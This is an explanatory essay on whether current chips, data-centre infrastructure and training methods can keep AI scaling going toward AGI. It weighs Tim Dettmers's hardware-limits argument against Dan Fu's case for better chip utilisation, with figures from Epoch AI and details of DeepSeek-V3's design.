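# Whether current hardware, training infrastructure and machine-learning methods will suffice for the next generations of AI systems

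## What training a frontier model requires

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It is built around a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means running enormous quantities of text and other data through the network and repeatedly adjusting the weights to make its predictions more accurate. Companies do this in data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. More chips, better chips and longer training runs all contributed to this growth.

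Researchers disagree about how far this growth can go and what it will bring. Their usual reference point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Some argue that today's chips, networks, storage and learning methods will become inadequate before AI reaches that point. Others see ample room for further progress, or expect existing AI to help build whatever is missing. Much of the dispute depends on the physical details of a training run.

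### The run, step by step

Engineers first gather the training data, remove duplicates and errors, and split it into tokens, which are fragments of about a word or less that the network can handle as numbers. Lynn (2025), in *Demystifying Data Flows through typical LLM training*, puts the total at up to several petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Lynn, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD, describes the storage for one cluster of 9,216 chips. Incoming data goes to a 6.1-petabyte store in a separate building. A faster 10.2-petabyte store is next to the chips, and solid-state drives inside the servers add another 35.4 petabytes.

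The chips are accelerators, designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs. Nearly all of a network's work consists of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results, and an accelerator does many of these calculations at once. A single multiplication or addition of decimal numbers is a FLOP. Analysts use Nvidia's H100 as a common unit for counting chips. According to Epoch AI, it performs about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

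An accelerator can't calculate until data reaches it, so designers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the chip. AMD's MI300X has 192 gigabytes of HBM with a theoretical peak speed of 5.3 terabytes per second. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) conclude in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a survey of accelerator designs, that peak arithmetic speed is rarely the limiting factor by itself, and that moving data through memory and between chips often takes most of the time and energy.

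In the simplest arrangement, each accelerator holds a full copy of the model and receives its own batch of data. A training step then goes as follows.

1. In the forward pass, the accelerator runs its batch through the network layer by layer (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers) and produces a prediction for each token. It compares the predictions with the real data and computes the error.
2. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how a small change would raise or lower the error. These values are the gradients.
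3. The accelerators exchange gradients over the network and combine them, an operation that engineers call all-reduce. Each chip has seen different data, so without this exchange the copies would drift apart.
4. Every accelerator adjusts its weights using the combined gradients, takes the next batch and starts again, until the data runs out.

This arrangement does not work for frontier models, because one accelerator cannot hold them. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and at two bytes each they fill 810 gigabytes, more than four times the memory of an MI300X. Training needs additional memory for gradients and intermediate results. Developers therefore also split the model itself across accelerators, which must then exchange results during every pass.

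How engineers split a model across chips depends on the speed of the links between them. In Lynn's example, eight MI300X chips share a server with a total of 1.5 terabytes of HBM, and each chip has seven direct links of 128 gigabytes per second. Newer designs use switches to extend fast links across a whole rack, the cabinet that holds a stack of servers. Between racks, data travels over a slower network, through cards that carry 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. A chip can exchange data with its own memory roughly a hundred times faster than with a chip in another rack. Engineers therefore keep the parts of a model that constantly exchange data on the fast links, and use the slower network for data that isn't needed until the end of a step.

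The servers also save a copy of the model's current state, called a checkpoint, to storage at intervals. Some part will fail during a run of several months on many thousands of chips. When that happens, the engineers restart from the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since.

### After pre-training

All of this describes pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the training software adjusts the weights according to how well the model did.

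Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that for years most developers used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training, which comprises RL and the other finishing stages. This began to change around September 2024 with "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates, on limited data, that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold and still reach the same performance. Developers responded by putting more computing into RL. xAI said that it used ten times as much computing on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* treats this as further evidence of a general move towards post-training.

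Once the model is in service, the load on the hardware changes. The model can process a user's question all at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, but it writes the answer one token at a time. For every token, the chip has to fetch the weights and a growing store of intermediate results from the conversation so far. Xu and colleagues describe this second phase as limited by memory bandwidth. RL has the same limitation, because a model must write out its attempts before they can be graded.

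Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving models to users, which leaves fewer for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides leading developers' computing into research, training and serving. Published figures for a model's "training compute" normally cover only the final run, which costs far less than all the computing used for research and development. Drawing on press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with a projected $9 billion in 2025. A single very large run at the time cost around half a billion dollars.

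### How long a run takes

In Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the compute used in a training run. The first is to count the operations. Each weight takes about two FLOP per token in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four in the backward pass, so the total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 16 trillion tokens.

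The other way starts from the hardware, and turned round it gives the length of a run:

**training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run uses. Waiting for memory and the network keeps it well below 100%. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, though Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a post from a company that sells AI computing, puts some recent ones nearer 20%. Llama 3.1 trained on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, which works out at a utilisation of about 38%, within Epoch AI's range.

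Grok 4, released in July 2025, is a larger example. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lists it as the largest known run, although later models may well have exceeded it. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would deliver 3.5 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP per second at 35% utilisation. It would complete a run of this size in about 14 million seconds, or 165 days. At 20% utilisation, the run would take 289 days.

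The real run probably went differently. Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which is only 103 days on 100,000 chips and would require about 56% utilisation. Both estimates rest largely on vague public statements by xAI, so a mismatch of this size is unsurprising. The same analysis puts the electricity at 310 gigawatt-hours and the cost at $490 million.

The table applies the formula to training runs of different sizes on this imaginary cluster. The last row shows the size Epoch AI has forecast as feasible by 2030.

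| Run | Total FLOP | Time on 100,000 chips at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 13 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 165 days |
| Forecast for 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | about 180 years |

Even the largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, would need about 12 years for the last of these, assuming the dashboard's figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents and leaving the other assumptions unchanged.

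Longer training runs do not help much, because chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way. Past a certain length, a developer would do better to start later with better tools. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months, with a range from six to fourteen, and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027. To fit 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP into nine months at 35% utilisation, a developer would need the equivalent of about 24 million H100s. Faster chips or higher utilisation would reduce the number of physical chips needed, but total computing throughput would still have to grow enormously.

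### What the extra computing buys

Developers accept such costs because larger runs have, so far, produced better models in a fairly regular way. A scaling law is a measured relation between a model's error and the computing, data and size that went into it. In its simplest form it reads

**error = floor + a × C⁻ᵇ**

where C is the computing, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many smaller runs. The floor is the error that no model can avoid, since nobody can predict text perfectly. What remains above the floor shrinks by the same proportion each time the computing grows tenfold.

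The proportion can be small. If b = 0.05, for example, ten times the computing removes about 11% of the avoidable error. Removing 11% of what remains takes another factor of ten, or a hundred times the original amount, and halving the avoidable error takes about a million times the original amount. Each equal step of improvement therefore requires multiplying the computing again. OpenAI's practice matched this pattern until GPT-5. By Epoch's account, it raised training compute about a hundredfold with each earlier whole-numbered GPT generation.

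Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who doubts that AGI will come, says in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that "linear progress needs exponential resources", in physics as well as in AI. People who are optimistic about scaling can accept this rule, so the disagreement is over how long computing can keep growing exponentially. If it grows fivefold every year, it will increase a millionfold in less than nine years, and progress will stay steady for as long as that growth lasts.

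A scaling law holds for a given method, and methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that each year of algorithmic progress is equivalent to about a threefold increase in computing, with a range of two to six times. The formula also predicts only a model's prediction error. Models with lower error have usually been more useful, but the formula does not predict whether a model can run a laboratory or learn a new job.

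### Three questions in one

"Will it suffice?" is therefore really three questions.

1. **Can chips improve?** This concerns the speed of each accelerator, the memory that feeds it and the share of its peak speed that programmers can put to use.
2. **Can companies build enough chips and join them?** A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs factories, memory and electricity on a much larger scale, and then networks and storage that let millions of chips work on one model despite constant failures.
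3. **Do the methods turn computing into ability?** The training-time formula has nothing to offer here, because a developer could complete an enormous run on schedule and still end up with a model that lacks something essential.

People with opposed views are often answering different questions from this list, so they can disagree about AGI without disagreeing about any facts. They also define AGI differently. Some include physical work and others don't, and Toner, an AI-policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, observes that today's best systems already meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'.

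## The view that chips are close to their physical limits

Dettmers argues against AGI mainly on the grounds that hardware cannot support much more growth. Until 2024 he specialised in quantisation, storing a network's numbers in fewer bits to save memory, and his software for it has millions of downloads a month. He considers existing AI useful. A month after *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he wrote that agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, should produce more than 90% of code and text.

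His argument runs as follows.

1. Computation is physical. A chip has to bring data to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and as transistors shrink, arithmetic gets cheaper much faster than moving data does.
2. Steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. GPUs used to improve exponentially as well, which cancelled this out, so developers got steady progress for a roughly steady growth in cost.
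3. GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores (circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one go), HBM, hardware that copies data in the background, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.
4. Engineers can still improve how the chips in a rack or data centre work together, but those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.
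5. That leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

His definition of AGI is also demanding, since it includes the ability to do physical work, which he calls the largest sector of the economy. He expects robots to have a limited effect because he thinks data from the physical world costs too much to collect and most of the tasks that factories haven't automated, such as stitching sleeves onto T-shirts, aren't worth automating. These claims are compatible with AI matching people at desk work, and only his hardware argument counts against that.

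### The memory wall

Engineers call the difficulty of feeding a chip with data the memory wall. A chip works in clock cycles, and a one-gigahertz chip runs through a billion of them per second. *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning* (Dettmers, 2023) lists how many cycles common operations take on Nvidia's Ampere chips, the generation that includes the A100.

| Operation | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
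| Fetch data from the GPU's main memory | about 380 |
| Fetch it from the L2 cache, a smaller store on the chip | about 200 |
| Fetch it from the store beside each group of cores | about 34 |
| Multiply two numbers and add a third | 4 |
| Multiply two 4 × 4 blocks of numbers on a tensor core | 1 |

The on-chip stores use the same technology, but fetching data from a larger one takes longer, in large part because the data has further to travel.

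Faster arithmetic therefore helps less and less. In a simplified example, Dettmers multiplies two 32 × 32 grids of numbers. Without tensor cores, this takes 504 cycles: 200 to fetch the data, 272 to read it from nearby memory and 32 for the arithmetic. Tensor cores cut the total to 235 cycles, only one of which is arithmetic, so infinitely fast tensor cores would reduce it by less than another half a percent. The H100 lowers the average to about 200 cycles by fetching the next block while it works on the current one.

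Programmers get around the memory wall mainly by reusing data. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² numbers, so each number is used in about n operations. Large matrices are multiplied in blocks, and doubling the width of the blocks doubles the operations per number fetched, provided that the blocks fit in fast memory. Larger caches therefore help. Nvidia's Ada GPUs had up to 72 megabytes of L2 cache, compared with 6 on Ampere's consumer cards, and Dettmers estimated that the larger cache made the matrix multiplications in one small language model 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

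A chip with the H100's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the MI300X's 5.3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth would have to perform almost 190 operations on every byte it fetches to stay busy. Training can approach this level of reuse because it applies each weight to many tokens at once. When the chip writes an answer for a single user, each new token takes two operations per weight, and a 16-bit weight occupies two bytes. The chip therefore performs only one operation per byte, and its arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time.

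Companies therefore process many users' requests together, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. But each conversation needs its own memory, and that memory fills up. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research report on the memory of AI systems, that the open model Qwen3 needs about 100 times as much data per operation when it writes an answer as when it processes the question.

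Training runs also lose time waiting for data from memory, which is why Dettmers treats memory bandwidth as one of the best single guides to a GPU's real speed. Moving data now takes more energy than computing with it, according to *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year research plan by academics and engineers from companies including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI.

The computing speed of AI chips has been growing faster than their memory capacity. Between Nvidia's V100 and its GB200, according to Li and colleagues, the number of operations per second for each gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold. Some of that increase may come from smaller number formats. A 4-bit number takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one, so if the count includes 4-bit operations, the real mismatch is smaller than the figure suggests.

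Memory bandwidth is a bottleneck, but it has increased almost sixfold, from 900 gigabytes per second on the V100 to 1,555 on the A100 and 5,300 on the MI300X. It has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, but Dettmers himself expects faster high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Smaller numbers or better chips

The claim that GPUs peaked around 2018 is easier to test, as long as the test counts gains from smaller number formats separately from other gains. When a chip switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, it can do about twice as many operations per second with much the same circuitry, and each number takes half the memory. Dettmers is right that this source of gains is nearly used up. Designers can halve a 4-bit format only twice before reaching a single bit. Fewer bits also make training less stable. In 2023 he warned that large models could crash in training or produce nonsense at 8 bits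 unless developers kept a few parts of the calculation at higher precision.

Epoch AI has a measure that helps show whether chips have improved apart from the move to smaller number formats. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each, then divides by the price. The H100 performs 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats, so using the smaller format doesn't raise its score. The table shows the results for some widely sold chips, with the H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. The GB200 and GB300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

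| Chip | Quarter | Performance per dollar | Buyers' spending that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Q1 2023 | 0.63 | $0.8 billion |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | Q1 2023 | 0.80 | $1.8 billion |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | Q4 2025 | 1.00 | $0.6 billion |
| Nvidia GB200 | Q4 2025 | 1.76 | $15.5 billion |
| Nvidia GB300 | Q4 2025 | 2.33 | $32.0 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Q4 2025 | 4.38 | $1.3 billion |
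| Google TPU v6e | Q4 2025 | 5.88 | $1.6 billion |

Across all chips sold, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36–66%). Until the middle of 2024, growth was only about 6% a year, and an observer at that point could reasonably have seen a plateau. After that, performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

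These figures contradict the third premise as Dettmers states it. A dollar spent on a GB300 buys about 3.7 times as much computing as a dollar spent on an A100. The A100, which went on sale in 2020, already had 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and HBM. The comparison excludes the automatic gain from 8-bit and 4-bit numbers and uses peak speeds, which background copying does not affect. So most of the 3.7-fold gain must have come from something not on his list.

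There are reasons not to read too much into the exact numbers:

- The measure doesn't require every chip to use the same format. If designers gave the GB300 extra circuitry for 4-bit work, some of its lead comes from there.
- Prices reflect bargaining as well as engineering. The H100 gained between 2023 and 2025 because its estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while other prices rose.
- Google's and Amazon's chips look especially good partly because Epoch AI counts what the two companies pay their manufacturers. Nvidia's prices include a large profit.
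- Peak speed ignores the memory wall, so actual workloads may have gained less.

The longer record partly supports Dettmers. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 from 2016. Combined with the table, this implies that performance per dollar rose roughly tenfold in the four years from the P100 to the A100, and less than fourfold in the five years from the A100 to the GB300. Tensor cores, a one-off feature, arrived in the earlier period and seem to have produced an unusually large jump. Progress since then appears slower but still substantial.

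Measurements at a fixed precision also show improvement. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, reports that speed per chip at 16 bits grew by 36% a year, with a similar trend at 32 bits. Tensor cores and special number formats added further gains. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which counts only 32-bit operations, also records a rise. Neither result rules out a slowdown after 2018, because a long-run trend can hide a recent change. The figures from 2023 onwards are better evidence of whether there was one.

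Energy efficiency has followed a similar path. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, gives 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second per watt for the H100 at 16 bits, or about 700 watts for 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that efficiency, the 24 million H100s needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would draw about 17 gigawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, it will nearly quadruple in four years, and the same run would then need a little over 4 gigawatts. That trend was measured before Blackwell went on sale, so it doesn't show whether the newest chips have kept to it.

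Chips have physical limits, and one of them may be near. For decades, chipmakers have relied on making transistors smaller. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* describes several effects that now make this harder, including electrons that leak through very thin barriers and random variation in the light that prints the circuits. An industry roadmap from 2022 projected that this shrinking would slow down and level off around 2028. Dettmers could therefore be right about this one source of improvement, but about ten years later than the date he gives. Designers could still use larger packages, stacked chips and better memory. Dettmers mentions better memory and chiplets (small chips combined in one package), but he expects little from them.

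### From slower chips to the end of scaling

Dettmers gives no calculation to show that scaling would end in a year or two if chips stopped improving now, and this step is the weakest part of the argument.

Better GPUs never came close to cancelling out the exponential cost of progress, although his second premise is that they once did. Performance per dollar has recently grown by about half each year, while the computing used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold. Measured in doublings, gains in performance per dollar account for only a quarter of that growth. Developers covered most of the rest by buying more chips and running them for longer, so their spending was already growing exponentially.

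Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. In a rough projection from that figure, the cost of a run reaches about $61 billion after three years if the computing used for training keeps growing fivefold a year and chips stop improving. If performance per dollar instead keeps rising by 49% a year, the cost grows about 3.4-fold a year and reaches $62 billion after four years. On these assumptions, three or four years of progress in chips allow about one extra year of scaling before a run costs about $60 billion.

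Even if Dettmers is wrong about chips, he may still be right that growth at the recent pace has to end soon, since no company can multiply its spending by three or more every year for long. The limit would then come from money, factories and electricity, and it would arrive gradually. Companies that face a limit on each chip can still buy more chips. They can also get more out of the ones they have, as Dan Fu, a researcher at the computing company Together AI, argues in reply to Dettmers.

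Dettmers thinks that better methods, which could help get around the limits of chips, are nearly exhausted too. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, alternates between processing each token separately and gathering information from other tokens through a step called attention. He regards this as close to the most efficient arrangement that physics allows, and expects further work on attention to bring only small gains. He gives no proof or measurement to support this judgement, and the estimated threefold gain from better algorithms each year is evidence against it.

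He points out that Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two Chinese developers with far fewer chips than the leading American companies, have built models close to the frontier, and he says he prefers one of them for programming. He concludes that expensive data centres may lose their value if better methods can replace scale. But if such methods can replace scale, the end of scaling also matters less for AGI.

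### Racks, memory and what a superintelligence could do

Dettmers uses "rack-level gains" to mean mostly faster handling of the key-value cache, the growing store of intermediate results from each conversation. When many chips serve a model together, they have to pass this cache around efficiently. He thinks there is essentially one good way to design such a system, that building it takes hard work but little invention, and that companies will have finished doing so by 2027.

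Other engineers think the server layout can still change. In today's servers, each GPU comes with its own HBM, so a company that needs more memory has to buy more GPUs, even if it doesn't need the extra computing power. Li and colleagues propose a large pool of cheaper memory that all the GPUs share through a new connecting chip. Software would move data into each GPU's own memory just before use. In their simulations, four GPUs with this pool matched or beat eight H200s in a conventional server at running several large models. That would be a big rack-level gain if it worked in practice, but so far the evidence is their own simulation, which covers serving models but not training.

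Chen and colleagues' plan has a much more ambitious target of making AI training and use a thousand times more efficient within ten years, which means doubling efficiency every year. They accept that the memory wall is the main obstacle. They propose stacking memory and arithmetic circuits, doing some of the computing inside the memory itself, and designing models and chips together. Chips that improved by 40% a year would become only about 29 times more efficient over the decade, so the rest of the gain would have to come from better models or a sharp break with that trend. The plan is a goal, not a forecast, so it's weak evidence that such gains will arrive, but it suggests that many specialists, including some at chipmakers, don't believe they have run out of ideas.

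Dettmers adds that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would not help much. It would still need exponentially growing resources for each further improvement, so he expects it to fill gaps in what people can do rather than set off a runaway process. He also says it would not speed up the development, manufacturing, testing or integration of HBM.

This is more convincing for manufacturing and testing than for design. Factories take time to build and engineers have to test physical parts, however clever the designer is, and the current shortage of HBM is a shortage of production. For design, Chen and colleagues expect AI to automate much of the work, and Dettmers doesn't explain why faster design would leave the pace of HBM unchanged. His claim would follow if manufacturing and testing took up nearly all the time between generations, but he gives no figures for that.

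### An earlier forecast

He made a similar prediction in 2020, in a discussion of AI forecasts on the web forum LessWrong. Posting as tim_dettmers, he argued that AGI was physically impossible on classical computers. He cited limits such as the size of atoms, the heat that a surface can shed and the speed of light. He wrote that computers would reach these limits "within a couple of years" and that models would not improve much further. He thought two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic, with perhaps another one or two from networks that use only part of their weights for each token. He left open only one route to AGI, quantum computing, around 2035 to 2037.

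The timing was wrong, as models improved greatly after 2020. He had also expected communication between chips to limit the size of clusters, noting that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time. But four years later, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs at an ordinary level of utilisation. He called memory with stacked layers almost uneconomic to make, but accelerators now depend on it.

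His numerical limit is harder to judge because he did not say what unit of capability he meant. If he meant training compute, growth of fivefold a year for five years would multiply it by about 3,000, or three and a half orders of magnitude, which is well past his basic figure but within the upper one. He also defined AGI more strictly than many people do, requiring a system that makes no "silly" mistakes. He said that with a looser definition, his forecast would have been close to that of a colleague who gave existing techniques a 25% chance of leading to AGI.

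The failure of the earlier forecast doesn't refute the newer one, but it is a reason to want more evidence for a short deadline. The newer forecast dates from December 2025, so its two years run until the end of 2027. Models have become considerably more capable in 2026, which counts against his suspicion that Google's latest Gemini model marked a plateau. But he allowed for at least one more year of scaling, and some of the gains come from better methods, so this doesn't settle the matter. Better tests will be whether the generation of chips after Blackwell again raises performance per dollar at equal precision, and whether developers are still completing much larger training runs in 2028.

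## The view that existing chips are far from fully used

About a week after Dettmers published his essay, Dan Fu answered it with one called "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Fu is an assistant professor at UC San Diego and leads the team at Together AI that writes kernels, the small programs that tell a GPU how to carry out each step of a model's arithmetic. He accepts that chips have real limits but thinks AI developers are still far from them. Together AI's summary gives his main reasons:

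- Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed. When chips serve finished models to users, the figure is often below 10%.
- Better kernels, models designed around the hardware and training with 4-bit numbers could recover much of the rest.
- Existing models understate what the hardware can do, because developers trained them on older chips. Clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had barely come into use.

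Together AI sells computing power, and Fu's job is to get more out of chips. He knows the subject well, but his employer benefits if customers believe existing chips can do much more.

### What the 20% measures

The 20% figure holds up if utilisation is measured against the chips' peak speed for 8-bit numbers. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. They measured 385 trillion useful operations per second on each chip, which they give as 39% of the peak for 16-bit numbers. But DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so utilisation against that peak was about 20%.

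Meta reported a speed of 390 trillion operations per second per chip in training the largest version of Llama 4, also with 8-bit numbers, in an announcement quoted by the forum commentator Vladimir Nesov. If Meta used H100s, that is again about 20% of their peak 8-bit speed.

Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with 16-bit numbers, was trained at about 380 trillion operations per second per chip. All three runs therefore got nearly the same amount of arithmetic out of each chip, and utilisation appears to have halved mainly because 8-bit training doubled the theoretical peak without an obvious gain in the speed that developers achieved. However, DeepSeek-V3 needs more communication than Llama 3.1 and ran on chips with slower links, so 8-bit arithmetic may have made up for time lost to communication.

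The change of yardstick probably also explains most of the difference from older figures. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on networks for very large data centres, cites earlier work in which large clusters reached 40–60% of capacity. Those runs almost certainly used 16-bit numbers, since Zhao and colleagues know of no large open model before DeepSeek-V3 that used 8-bit training.

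Some figures may cover a company's whole stock of chips. The Information, citing someone who saw an internal memo, reports that xAI had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2026 and utilisation of around 11%. A researcher at a rival company called this appallingly low, but said that most of xAI's competitors find it hard to pass 40%.

### Where the rest goes

An accelerator's arithmetic units wait for other chips as well as for memory. DeepSeek splits the layers of its model among groups of chips, which pass data along like an assembly line. Some chips sit idle at the start and end of each training step, and these gaps took up 2.1 of the 19.9 seconds in a step.

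Communication also uses part of the chip. DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of the 132 groups of cores on each H800 to move and combine data during training. Together with the gaps, this would limit utilisation to about 76% even if everything else ran perfectly.

Engineers try to send data while the chips are calculating, but the chips have to wait when the next calculation needs data that hasn't arrived. Gherghescu and colleagues modelled training in a hypothetical $100 billion data centre with 1.67 million GPUs. They calculated that chips training an ordinary transformer would spend 5% of each step waiting for the network. The figure was 20% for a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. The calculation assumed perfect network software, so real losses would be higher.

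Uneven work causes further delays because a step can't finish until the slowest chip does. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design* reports that a mixture of chip types made xAI's first large cluster inefficient for training, and that Anthropic is using it to serve models instead. Chips also sit idle between experiments while researchers study the results and decide what to run next.

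In serving, GPUs also lose time starting and stopping many separate kernels and waiting for the first piece of data to arrive from memory. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculate that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200 should allow about 3,000 tokens per second for a single user in one test, but these delays keep GPUs far below that. Bandwidth roughly doubles or triples with each generation of chips, but the memory delay has not improved at all. Fu's company is working on software that combines kernels, but software can't make the memory respond sooner.

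Dettmers's essay already contains a reply to Fu. Dettmers writes that a designer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations per second, but most of them would be "useless FLOPS" because memory couldn't keep up. If so, low utilisation results from the memory wall, and the unused 80% of capacity was never available in practice.

This is a good objection to the figures for serving, because memory limits the speed of serving. It is less convincing for training, where much of the loss comes from idle gaps, communication and unevenly divided work. The difference in utilisation between xAI and its rivals also suggests that software and organisation matter a great deal, although the companies may measure it differently.

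### What better use would be worth

Raising utilisation from 20% to 60% would triple the computing a developer gets from the same chips. On the imaginary cluster of 100,000 chips, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 96 days instead of 289.

But 60% of an H100's 8-bit peak is more than its entire 16-bit peak. A developer could reach that 60% only by doing most of the arithmetic in 8 bits and keeping the chips far busier than DeepSeek or Meta did. For a developer who stays with 16-bit numbers and already gets 40%, reaching 60% would give only 1.5 times as much computing.

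Nobody can use 100% of a chip's capacity, because some calculations have to wait for others and some contain too little arithmetic to keep the chip busy. *Computation-Bandwidth-Memory Trade-offs* (Fan, Weng and Li, 2025) also points out that fixing one bottleneck can worsen another. For example, a developer who is short of memory can discard intermediate results and recalculate them in the backward pass, but this uses extra arithmetic.

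### DeepSeek-V3: designing the model around the chip

DeepSeek had a strong reason to use its hardware well. It used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. The H800's links inside the server carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Zhao and colleagues explain how DeepSeek designed the model and the network to suit these chips.

| Design choice | Result | Alternative |
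|---|---|---|
| Compressed attention memory | 70 kilobytes per token | 516 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Mixture of experts | 250 billion operations per training token | 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B |
| 8-bit numbers | 1 byte per number | 2 bytes at 16 bits |
| Multi-plane network | $4,390 per connection | $7,500 with three layers of switches |

The attention memory in the table is the key-value cache. DeepSeek-V3 learns during training to compress it into a much shorter list of numbers. A 100,000-token conversation takes up about 7 gigabytes, compared with 52 for Llama 3.1 405B, so the chip fetches less data for each new token and can hold more users' conversations at once.

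A mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic a model needs by using only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. Within a mixture-of-experts layer, a small routing network sends each token to eight of 256 specialised sections, called experts, and one further expert processes every token.

The experts are on different servers, so this design creates a lot of network traffic. Data moves about four times as fast inside a server as between servers. DeepSeek therefore trained the model with each token limited to experts on at most four servers. Each of those servers receives the token once and passes it to the right chips over the faster internal links. At worst, the slower network between servers carries four copies of a token instead of eight.

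Training with 8-bit numbers risks rounding errors. DeepSeek reduced them by giving each small block of numbers its own scale and adding up the results at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss of accuracy compared with 16-bit training was below 0.25%.

The multi-plane network saves money by connecting each of the eight GPUs in a server to a separate network. Each of these networks is small enough to need only two layers of switches, and together they could connect up to 16,384 GPUs. In DeepSeek's tests on 2,048 GPUs, training ran at the same speed as on a conventional single network.

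DeepSeek-V3's savings depend on which model it is compared with. Llama 3.1 405B is a large model that uses all its weights for every token. Compared with the smaller Qwen-2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 does only about 37% less arithmetic, although it still needs less than a quarter as much attention memory.

Most of the saving in arithmetic also comes from needing fewer operations, and DeepSeek-V3's utilisation was ordinary. The case supports Fu's broader claim that clever design can get much more out of existing chips, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the idle 80%. These savings also overlap with the yearly gains from better algorithms that Epoch AI estimates, so adding the two would count some progress twice.

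### What DeepSeek wants from chipmakers

Zhao and colleagues devote much of their paper to problems they could not solve in software, and on these they agree with much of Dettmers's diagnosis. They say that models' demand for memory grows more than tenfold a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50%. They ask for memory stacked directly on the arithmetic circuits, and for separate hardware to handle communication so that the GPU cores now used for it can do calculations instead.

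They also want chips that keep more digits when adding up 8-bit results. They invented a number format for exchanging data between chips that kept more accuracy than standard 8-bit formats. They gave it up because converting to and from it could add 50–100% to the communication time on current GPUs.

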